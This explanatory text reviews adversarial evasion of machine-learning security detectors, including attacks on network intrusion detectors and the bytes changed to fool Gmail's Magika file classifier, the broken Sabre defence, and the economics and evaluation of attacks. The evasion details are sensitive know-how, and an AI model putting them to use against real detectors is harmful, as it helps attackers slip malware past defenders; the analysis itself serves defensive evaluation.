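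The antivirus case shows how long an evasion method can remain useful. Raff and colleagues point out that the attack was a rediscovery of one on spam filters that Lowd and Meek had described in 2005. Cylance's software was especially exposed because home users could buy it, so attackers could get a copy to study. The review recommends making the model itself more robust in this case, but in most of the others it prefers changes to the surrounding system, such as requiring a second proof of identity.

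The review's result depends partly on which cases it excluded. Raff and colleagues left out cases with no independent description and attacks that people had carried out without algorithms, such as the one in which Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. The eight remaining cases are therefore weak evidence of how often attackers defeat machine learning by ordinary means, as the phishers did. The review does show that, by 2023, public evidence of malicious attacks using more technical methods was scarce.

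The review also rates how likely each kind of attack is, based on the researchers' judgement, and puts the chance of poisoning close to zero. The researchers looked for poisoning attacks by people with limited knowledge of the target and found no examples, but that is weak evidence about poisoning in systems that keep learning from outside traffic. The review excluded Tay, which was such a system, from the count.

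### Are attacks on network detectors practical?

The same doubt applies to research on network intrusion detectors, including the anomaly detectors that watch a company's traffic. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) reviewed evasion research published since 2022 and listed the conditions each attack depends on. Many of these conditions are hard to meet outside a laboratory.

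One obstacle for attackers is that an outsider normally cannot see a network detector's verdicts, whereas a spammer can use a test account to see which messages get through. Without those verdicts, the outsider cannot use searches that depend on probing the detector. An intruder may learn something from being blocked, but gets no feedback from a detector that only alerts its operator.

Another obstacle is producing real traffic that matches the altered numbers. Many experimental attacks don't show whether real connections could do this, and neither do the distances that Zhao and Hassan calculated. A real connection must still carry out the attack, and the change must survive all the processing before the data reaches the detector. Zhao and Hassan's other experiment, which added connections, largely avoids this problem.

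elShehaby and Matrawy regard attacks that need no probes as the most practical. An attacker can alter traffic at random, which gives inconsistent results, or train a copy of the detector on similar traffic and design the disguise against the copy. How practical the second method is depends on the traffic the attacker can get. Kloft and Laskov's assumption that the attacker can listen to the detector's traffic is reasonable for someone who already controls a computer inside the network, but much less so for someone outside.

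The researchers also tested the effect of repeatedly retraining the detector. They report that retraining can make gradient-based attacks less effective, even when the detector is not shown any disguised attacks. This is probably because the attacker designs a disguise for one version of the detector and then faces a newer one. An attacker who can copy each new version would be hindered less, but would have to redo the work each time. Retraining also gives poisoners the openings described earlier, so it may not improve overall security even if it makes evasion harder.

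Their other test shows how much a robustness experiment can differ from a real attack. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), elShehaby and Matrawy compared about 2,200 configurations of neural networks that classify network traffic. They varied the number of layers, the number of features and other design choices, and attacked each network with three gradient-based methods. Networks with fewer layers were harder to fool on average. Networks that used more features were generally easier to fool, although those with the smallest set, 12 features, were sometimes easier to fool than those with 30.

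The attacker in these tests knew everything about the network and could change its input numbers directly. elShehaby and Matrawy call this access highly unrealistic, but argue that a design that withstands such an attacker should do even better against weaker ones. That argument holds only if the search was good enough to find the disguises that exist, and the three methods used, which are related, may miss many of them. The researchers' measure also counts every change from a correct label to an incorrect one as a success. A network that mistakes one kind of attack for another still raises an alarm, so some of these successes may not be evasions.

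These objections show that many published attacks would not work as described, but they do not rule out practical attacks. Both papers are drafts, and the researchers were still inviting comments on them. The conditions they consider unrealistic for an outsider may also be easy to meet for an employee or an intruder who has stolen the model.

### A production system that researchers could evade

Gmail met one such condition. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied how Gmail checks attachments for malware. Running every specialised scanner on every file would be too slow, so a neural network called Magika helps identify each file's type and send it to the right scanner. Google had published Magika, and Gmail was using the same version. An attacker could therefore download the exact model and search for ways to disguise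 malware without sending Gmail any test files.

Magika is a classifier trained on labelled files, not an anomaly detector. It reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, however large the file is. In a test on 1,130 files of 113 types, researchers made it misidentify 90% of them by changing five bytes per file. Those changes could have broken the files. When the researchers changed only bytes that seven common file formats leave free, they needed 13 bytes per file to reach 90%. With no limit on the number of these bytes they could change, they succeeded every time.

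With Google's permission, the researchers then sent a disguised malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account, and it arrived. This proves that the whole system could be evaded, but a demonstration with one file doesn't measure the success rate. The file also had to get past other checks, and the changes this required could prevent it from opening on some recipients' computers. They had chosen a malicious file that common antivirus programs did not recognise, because a known one might have failed an earlier check.

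A spammer on Facebook has to defeat each layer in turn, but in Gmail, fooling Magika sent the file to a scanner that was not designed for it, so the file avoided the strongest scanner. Adding layers therefore increases the attacker's effort only if the attacker can't use one layer to avoid another.

The researchers next measured how much it would help if Gmail used a secret version of Magika, retrained from a different random starting point. Disguises that changed ten bytes and were designed against one other copy fooled this version only 35% of the time. Raff and colleagues cite a similar rate, at most 33%, for attacks on other systems by people with imperfect knowledge. But the Gmail attacker could raise the rate again by training more copies and looking for a disguise that fooled all of them. A low success rate with one copy therefore reflects both the protection the secret provides and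 how little work the attacker has done.

A stronger defence scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. Against this defence, an attacker who trained 512 copies and changed 50 bytes succeeded only about 20% of the time. Google has deployed it. It protects against people who study the published model, but someone with the secret key and the private model could still evade it, and someone able to send a very large number of probes might too.

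Nasr and colleagues warn that the number of changed bytes does not fully measure an attacker's effort. An attacker can often change 1,000 bytes as easily as ten, as with pixels in an image. Training 512 copies takes computing time and a large collection of files, and the researchers gathered 20 million for theirs. Making the changes work in each format also took expert knowledge. The researchers did not record how many hours any of this took, so the experiment can't show whether fooling Magika was easier than the usual ways of hiding malicious software.

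### Not observed and not feasible

The attack was feasible before Google changed Gmail's defences, but Nasr and colleagues do not report that any criminal had used it. They agree that there are very few known cases of real attackers using gradients to cause harm. Incident records include only what people noticed and reported, so a feasible attack can be missing from them for several reasons.

Incident records undercount successful evasion because they include only the attacks that defenders discover. Suppose attackers carry out 900 simple attacks and 100 optimised ones. If defenders eventually discover half of the simple attacks but only 5% of the optimised ones, the records will contain 450 simple attacks and five optimised ones. Optimised attacks will then make up about 1% of recorded attacks, although they were 10% of all attacks. The discovery rates in this example are invented, and the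 real ones are unknown because nobody can count the attacks that went unnoticed.

A defender who finds a disguised file may not be able to tell how the attacker made it. Nasr and colleagues point out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the ones that work best, instead of calculating gradients. The result might look the same. If a record shows only that an attacker changed some bytes, investigators would need the attacker's tools or a log of the attempts to tell whether the attacker calculated gradients.

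Companies also decide what to publish, and a firm that discovers an evasion may keep quiet to protect its reputation or to avoid helping other attackers. Researchers got the phishing data because a company agreed to share it, and the weaknesses in Cylance and Proofpoint became public because outsiders reported them. These cases are useful evidence, but they are not a random sample of all attacks.

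Attackers may also use simple methods because those still work. Raff and colleagues note that standard tools for repackaging malware can defeat antivirus programs, so attackers have little need to target the machine learning model. The researchers expect attacks on the model to become the easiest option as ordinary security improves. Apruzzese and colleagues also caution that they cannot yet prove that real attackers do not compute gradients.

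Records therefore support some claims better than others. One well-documented case is enough to establish that an attack happens. Records can also show which methods are common among the attacks that defenders discover. Showing that a method is rare among all attacks would require an estimate of how many go undiscovered. No number of records can show that evasion is infeasible, because attackers who have never needed a method have never tested whether it works.

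## When worst-case and typical-attack results justify different decisions

Which of two detectors is better can depend on the attackers' budgets and on how freely they can choose their attacks. Detectors A and B, for example, have effort curves that cross. Four of the ten attacks take 1 unit of effort each to disguise from A and the other six take 9 each, while every attack takes 4 units to disguise from B.

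Suppose some attackers can put in up to 2 units of effort and the rest up to 5. Each attacker either picks one of the ten attacks at random or picks the one that is easiest to disguise.

| Attackers with 2 units and with 5 | Choice of attack | Share that get past A | Share that get past B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | Random | 40% | 20% |
| 30% and 70% | Random | 40% | 70% |
| 80% and 20% | Easiest | 100% | 20% |
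| 30% and 70% | Easiest | 100% | 70% |

The mix of attacker budgets affects only B's results, because an attacker with 5 units can disguise the same four attacks from A as an attacker with 2. If attacks are random, the detectors are equally good when 40% of attackers have 5 units. Being able to choose an attack helps only against A, because all ten are equally hard to disguise from B. Even a little choice helps a lot. Attackers who can use the easier of two random attacks get past A 67% of the time, and those who can choose from three succeed 83% of the time. In the second row, B would therefore be the better detector if attackers had three attacks to choose from.

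A worst-case test assumes the attacker knows the detector fully and can choose any attack, while a test on typical attacks bases the attacker's knowledge and choices on past behaviour. Suppose evading detector A takes at least 1 unit of effort and evading detector B takes at least 4. A worst-case attacker with a budget of 5 units evades both every time, so only the minimum effort distinguishes them. Which result to use depends on which attackers the defender is planning for.

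### Assuming that the attacker knows the design

Kloft and Laskov apply Kerckhoffs' principle to anomaly detectors. This rule from cryptography requires a system to stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. In cryptography, the only secret is a key, which its owner can replace quickly. A detector's closest equivalent to a key is its trained boundary, but anyone with similar data can approximate that boundary, and replacing it means retraining the detector.

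The principle applies even if some attackers don't know the design, because nobody can tell how long it will stay secret. An employee may leave with the model, or a thief may copy it unnoticed. A robustness figure that assumes the attacker has full knowledge still holds after a leak, but one that relies on secrecy does not, and the defender may never learn when the leak happened.

However, assuming that the attacker has full knowledge of the detector sets the effort of learning its design to zero, and for an outsider facing a network detector, that may be most of the effort. A defender who ignores it may reject a detector that would have kept out nearly all attackers. It makes sense to report both the effort needed with full knowledge and the effort needed to get that knowledge. For a secret version of Gmail's file classifier, the second figure would include the effort of training several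 stand-in copies.

Kloft and Laskov reject averages as evidence of security. Averages predict well when future data resemble past data, but an attacker who has studied the detector tries to produce data that differ from past data.

### Defences that passed weak tests

Published defences have often failed once someone attacked them with their design in mind. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, describe the problem as a gap between two quantities. The adversarial risk $L$ is the average loss when every input gets the worst change within a permitted distance. Nobody can usually compute it, so evaluators measure $\hat L(f)$, the loss caused by one particular attack method $f$. The difference is the model's obscurity to that method:

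$$\text{obscurity}(f) = L - \hat L(f).$$

As with a measured effort curve, a good result may only mean that $f$ is bad at finding disguises.

One of their cases is an anomaly detector in the strict sense. It uses a neural network, PixelCNN, to estimate how probable an image is, given the training images, and flags improbable ones. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 99.7% of disguised images when the attacker ignored the detector and only tried to fool an image classifier. Uesato and colleagues then searched for images that fooled the classifier and also received a high probability from PixelCNN. At the same threshold, the detector caught none of these images, and PixelCNN even rated them as more probable than the originals.

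They also attacked five ways of making image classifiers more robust:

| Defence | Accuracy in a test like the original one | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing the image first | 15% | 0% |
| Resizing and padding it at random | 36% | about 1% |
| Moving it towards more probable images | 75% | about 10% |
| Cleaning it with a neural network | 75% | 0% |
| Training on disguised images | 47% | about 47% |

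Uesato and colleagues picked the first four defences because they suspected the original tests had been too weak, so this is not a failure rate for defences in general. They had no such suspicion about the fifth, and it held up. The fourth had won a contest against more than 100 attack methods whose designers could not see the defences. It stopped attackers who knew nothing about it, and a defender who faces only such attackers could reasonably have used it. The mistake was to treat the contest result as evidence about attackers who know the defence.

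### The Sabre dispute

Six years later, reviewers at a leading security conference missed a similar failure. Diallo and Patras reported that their defence, Sabre, which filters images before classification, cut the success rate of the best attacks on a standard set of small photographs from 29% to 11%. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, reduced the classifier's accuracy under attack to 0% by changing one line of the evaluation code. The original line had replaced the gradient with a much less useful estimate.

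Carlini argues that Sabre's original results should have raised suspicion. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy was higher under attack (95.68%) than without an attack (83.57%). On images, accuracy stayed at about 93% even when the attacker could change every pixel by half its full range, which is enough to turn any picture solid grey.

Carlini prints the developers' full reply to these criticisms. They say that Sabre filters out noise more strongly when there is more of it, so attacked samples can end up cleaner than unattacked ones. They accept the point about grey pictures in theory, but say it does not guarantee that any attack method would find such changes. They had used "adaptive attacks" to mean choosing the best existing attack for each sample, and had left attacks designed against Sabre for future work. They also considered gradient-free attacks to be outside their threat model.

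Carlini answers that "adaptive attack" already had an established meaning, and that the paper did not say it was using a different one. He also points out that an attacker who can compute gradients can ignore them, so a threat model that allows gradient-based attacks must also allow attacks that don't use gradients.

The developers then changed the code three times, and Carlini attacked each version. The second version rounded the pixel values. When it rounded images of handwritten digits to pure black and white, his attack succeeded only 21% of the time, though he notes that an earlier study had reported 13% for rounding alone. With finer rounding, the attack always succeeded. He reduced the third version to 0% accuracy on the developers' own model of the photographs, and the fourth to 4%, which is worse than guessing among ten classes. He says the developers first told him that rounding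 was an essential part of Sabre left out of the code by accident, and later that they had originally tested a version without it. Their printed reply does not address the successful attacks, so Carlini's is the only account of that part of the dispute.

The developers' remark about grey pictures identifies the real disagreement. A disguise does no harm until someone finds it, so a defence that makes finding one very hard has some value. But Sabre did not make it hard. Each successful attack required changing one to three lines of code, although it took an expert to know which ones. Anyone who had chosen Sabre based on its published figures would have greatly overestimated the effort needed to defeat it.

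### Attackers who need a profit

An expert may be able to defeat a defence that no real attacker will bother to defeat. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, has argued for years that planning against every possible attack makes no sense for most internet users. When he set out the argument in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016), there were about two billion internet users. Even with two million criminals, there would be a thousand users for each one, so most users cannot have a determined attacker of their own.

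A criminal who wants money also needs the average gain per attack to exceed the average cost:

$$E[G] - C > 0.$$

The average gain includes the attacks that fail, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into money as well as breaking in. An attack that looks easy against one person can therefore be certain to lose money when tried against many. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose password is their dog's name. Learning that name might open the account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than it would bring in.

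Finding the right victims is hard because most people are not worth attacking. Let $d$ be the share who are, and suppose the attacker needs a share $T$ of attacks to pay off. Let $t$ be the share of worthwhile victims the attacker picks out and $u$ the share of other people picked by mistake. When $d$ is small, the attacker makes a profit only if

$$\frac{t}{u} \ge \frac{T}{d}.$$

If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in 20 has to succeed, the attacker's true positive rate must be at least 500 times the false positive rate. Herley compares this with screening mammograms, for which the ratio is about 14 after decades of research. The owner of an anomaly detector has the same difficulty, having to find a few attacks among many normal records. An attacker who targets only the most obvious victims can still make a profit, but leaves most of the others alone.

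Turning access into money can be even harder. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so a thief needs accomplices to forward the money irreversibly. Each accomplice is useful only once or twice. If accomplices are scarcer than stolen passwords, making passwords harder to steal may hardly reduce theft. Similarly, doubling the effort needed to evade a fraud detector may prevent little fraud if something else already limits it.

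This is a good argument about individual users, but it is weaker for the people who run detectors. A bank's fraud detector protects all its customers, so one way past it can work on every account. Herley acknowledges that the argument leaves out attackers who do not want money, and he accepts that defending against all attacks is appropriate in high-assurance settings. The effort an attack takes can also change. Herley classes emails based on research into each victim as attacks that do not scale, but software that did the research could make them scale.

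### Claims that nothing can refute

Herley's other objection is that a claim that a system is insecure cannot be refuted by the absence of harm, because harm may still come. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) mentions that he used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online shop for 15 years without incident, which does not refute the claim that such passwords are insecure. The same is true of any claim that a precaution is necessary. Refuting it would require a system that lacks the precaution and is known to be secure, and no observation can establish that a system will stay secure.

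As a result, defenders keep adding precautions and have no evidence that would let them drop one. Even if users with and without a precaution suffer equal harm, the precaution may still be useful. It may be a backup that matters only when another defence fails, or attackers may be using an easier route for now. The attack may also be so rare, say one user in a million each year, that a proper comparison would take millions of users and several years.

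Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a precaution should make a visible difference. A prediction such as "If 1,000 attackers with 2 units of effort each try a random attack on A this year, at least 300 will get through" can be refuted, unlike "Detector A is insecure", and it gives a defender a number to use. Testing the prediction would also show whether the action set and the assigned efforts were realistic.

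The best reply is that worst-case testing addresses the opposite kind of claim, that a defence is sufficient. Herley himself says that one successful attack is enough to refute such a claim. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims ought to develop through such counterexamples, much as Karl Popper thought scientific theories do. For example, worst-case testing can be used to try to refute the claim that "no disguise of less than 4 units gets past B". Carlini's attacks refuted the claim that Sabre was robust, whether or not any criminal would have attacked it, but they could not show that every user needed to replace it, because that depends on who would attack each user and what that user could lose.

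### Measures between the average and the worst case

Some researchers measure what happens under random changes instead of the worst change. Let $X'$ be a random alteration of an attack $x$, drawn from a distribution $p$. Adapted to a detector with score $s$ and threshold $\theta$, the probabilistic robustness is

$$\mathrm{PR}(x) = 1 - \Pr_{X' \sim p}\big(s(X') \le \theta\big),$$

the chance that the detector still flags the altered attack. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the equivalent for classifiers and credits the idea to a 2018 paper by Webb and colleagues. As *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) explains, worst-case research looks for any successful change within a given distance, while this measure gives the proportion of changes that succeed.

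Worst-case and probabilistic robustness can differ enormously. For the detector that accepts everything within 2 units of $(0,0)$, the attack at $(3,4)$ is 3 units from the accepted region, so an attacker who can move it by up to 4 units can evade the detector. But if the attacker picks a point at random within that distance, the chance of success is only about 4%, and it takes 17 tries to have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. With 100 features instead of two and the same distances, the chance per try falls below one in $10^{30}$, though the shortest way in is still 3 units. Probabilistic robustness is therefore a good measure for accidents and attackers who make blind changes, but not for attackers who search for a way in.

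*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes training models to be robust to most changes rather than all of them. It reports that this takes much less computing than worst-case training and no more training examples than ordinary learning, whereas worst-case training can need arbitrarily many. It is less clear how the two approaches compare in robustness. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier studies of methods that target most changes used tests that were not comparable with one another and rarely compared these methods with worst-case training.

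*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) objects that no finite sample can verify a claim of probabilistic robustness, but a sample can still limit the plausible rates of evasion. If none of 3,000 random alterations gets past a detector, the true rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. That may be enough to rule out accidental evasion, but an attacker who can automate 10,000 attempts could still expect ten successes at a rate of 0.1%.

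The result also depends on the distribution $p$, which is usually a guess. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) offers a deliberately cautious estimate for when $p$ is unknown. If $p$ can be any distribution within the permitted distance, the most cautious choice puts all its weight on a single change that works, and the measure becomes the worst case again.

For deliberate attacks, it is more useful to average over attackers than over random changes. Suppose there are $N$ attempts a year, a share $w_j$ of them by attackers of type $j$, who get past the detector with probability $q_j$ and cause a loss of $\ell_j$ each time. The expected loss is

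$$E[\text{loss}] = N \sum_j w_j\, q_j\, \ell_j .$$

Suppose that in 1,000 random attacks, 80% of attackers can spend 2 units and 20% can spend 5. If every success costs \$1,000, the loss is \$400,000 with A and \$200,000 with B. But attackers with larger budgets may also steal more. If those with 2 units take \$100 each time and those with 5 take \$10,000, the loss is \$832,000 with A and \$2 million with B. B still lets through half as many attacks as A, but all of them come from attackers with the larger budget.

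The shares $w_j$ are the least reliable part of this calculation because records omit undiscovered attacks. A defender who is unsure of them can use a range. If anywhere from 20% to 70% of attackers have 5 units and attacks are random, at most 40% get past A and at most 70% get past B. Planning for the worst plausible mix of attackers then favours A, even though planning for the worst single attacker, who can choose which attack to use, favours B.

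### Finding an evasion once and using it many times

A budget per attack hides the difference between discovering a disguise and applying it. Let $F$ be the one-off cost of finding a way past the detector and $c$ the cost of each use. The total for $n$ uses is

$$C(n) = F + cn,$$

so each use costs $c + F/n$ on average. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds little to the total, which happens when $F$ is large compared with $cn$.

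Suppose it costs \$20,000 to find an evasion and \$1 to use it, and each use brings in \$5. The attacker makes a profit after 5,000 uses. If the attacker puts the method into a tool and sells it for \$100, each buyer makes a profit after 25 uses and needs no skill. An attack that only one expert could carry out at first may then become the one that most defenders see.

A tool that automates disguises can reverse the ranking of A and B. In the mix with 80% of attackers on the smaller budget, B let through 20% of random attacks because few attackers could spend the 4 units needed to get past it. If a tool reduces that effort to 1 unit, every attacker gets past B, while A still lets through 40%. Data collected before the tool appeared would have made B look safer than A.

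Units of effort also measure different parts of an attacker's work. Probes and expert hours mostly measure the work of finding an evasion, while the number of edits is closer to the work of using it each time, which a script can reduce to almost nothing. Suppose one detector costs an attacker \$20,000 to defeat and then \$1 per attack, while another costs nothing to defeat but \$6 per attack. The first is more expensive for an attacker who plans fewer than 4,000 attacks, and the second is more expensive for one who plans more.

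Defenders can try to stop attackers from spreading the one-off effort of building an attack over many targets. Herley points to address space layout randomisation, which arranges a program's memory differently on each computer, so that an attack built for one may fail on the next. A vendor could similarly train a different detector for each customer. The detectors would have to be very different, because a disguise that works on even a third of them would still be worthwhile for a spammer with a million targets. Herley also suggests charges that grow with the number of attacks, such as a small fee for each email.

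Reuse also means a company cannot judge its risk from its own value alone. It may not be worth \$20,000 to an attacker, but if 10,000 companies use the same detector, one evasion can pay for itself across all of them. Some targets, by contrast, are worth the whole cost on their own. Herley (2010) argues in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that attackers who spend effort on each victim need victims whose value is much higher than average and visible from outside. A company whose wealth is large and obvious should expect someone to pay $F$ for a single use.

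### Which result to use for which decision

Someone who ranks products for many buyers does not know each buyer's attackers, so they should publish whole effort curves, measured with attacks adapted to each detector. If one product's curve is at least as high as another's at every budget, that product does at least as well against random attacks under any mix of budgets. If the curves cross, a single ranking would be wrong for some buyers. Separate figures for the effort to find an evasion and the effort to reuse it also matter here, because attackers gain the most from evading a popular product.

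Setting a security budget requires the expected loss. Raff and colleagues give a simple version for deciding whether to replace an ordinary model with a robust one. Let $a$ be the ordinary model's accuracy and $f$ the share of records that are disguised attacks. They assume that every disguise fools the ordinary model, while the robust model handles disguised attacks as well as it handles anything else. If an ordinary mistake costs $c_n$ and a missed attack costs $c_a$, their equation implies that the robust model is worth using as long as it is less accurate by no more than

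$$z = \frac{c_a f a}{c_n(1-f) + c_a f}.$$

With equal costs, this is $fa$. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of records are disguised attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models, partly because training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. But they add that a missed attack may cost far more than an ordinary mistake. If it costs 100 times as much, the robust model could be nearly 48 percentage points less accurate and break even. The decision therefore depends heavily on $f$ and on the ratio of the costs, which are harder to measure than accuracy.

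The robust model also has to process enough records to recover its extra training cost. Suppose every mistake costs \$10, the robust model is half a percentage point less accurate, and the other figures stay the same. It then saves 4.5 cents per record before training costs. If training costs an extra \$450,000, the savings cover that after 10 million records. A large bank might process that many within days, but a small shop never will.

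Where one breach would be catastrophic, the defender needs to know the least effort that any attack serving the attacker's purpose would take, assuming the attacker has full knowledge of the detector, and to compare it with the largest budget a credible attacker might have. If that budget is 3 units, B is good enough and A is not, even if every recorded attacker has used one of the six attacks that A handles well. If it is 5 units, neither detector is good enough, and the defender needs a control that still works after an attacker evades detection, such as keeping a signing key on a machine with no network connection. Expected loss is little help here, because calculating it requires the probability of something that may never have happened, and because a low average loss is of little use to an organisation that might not survive one breach.
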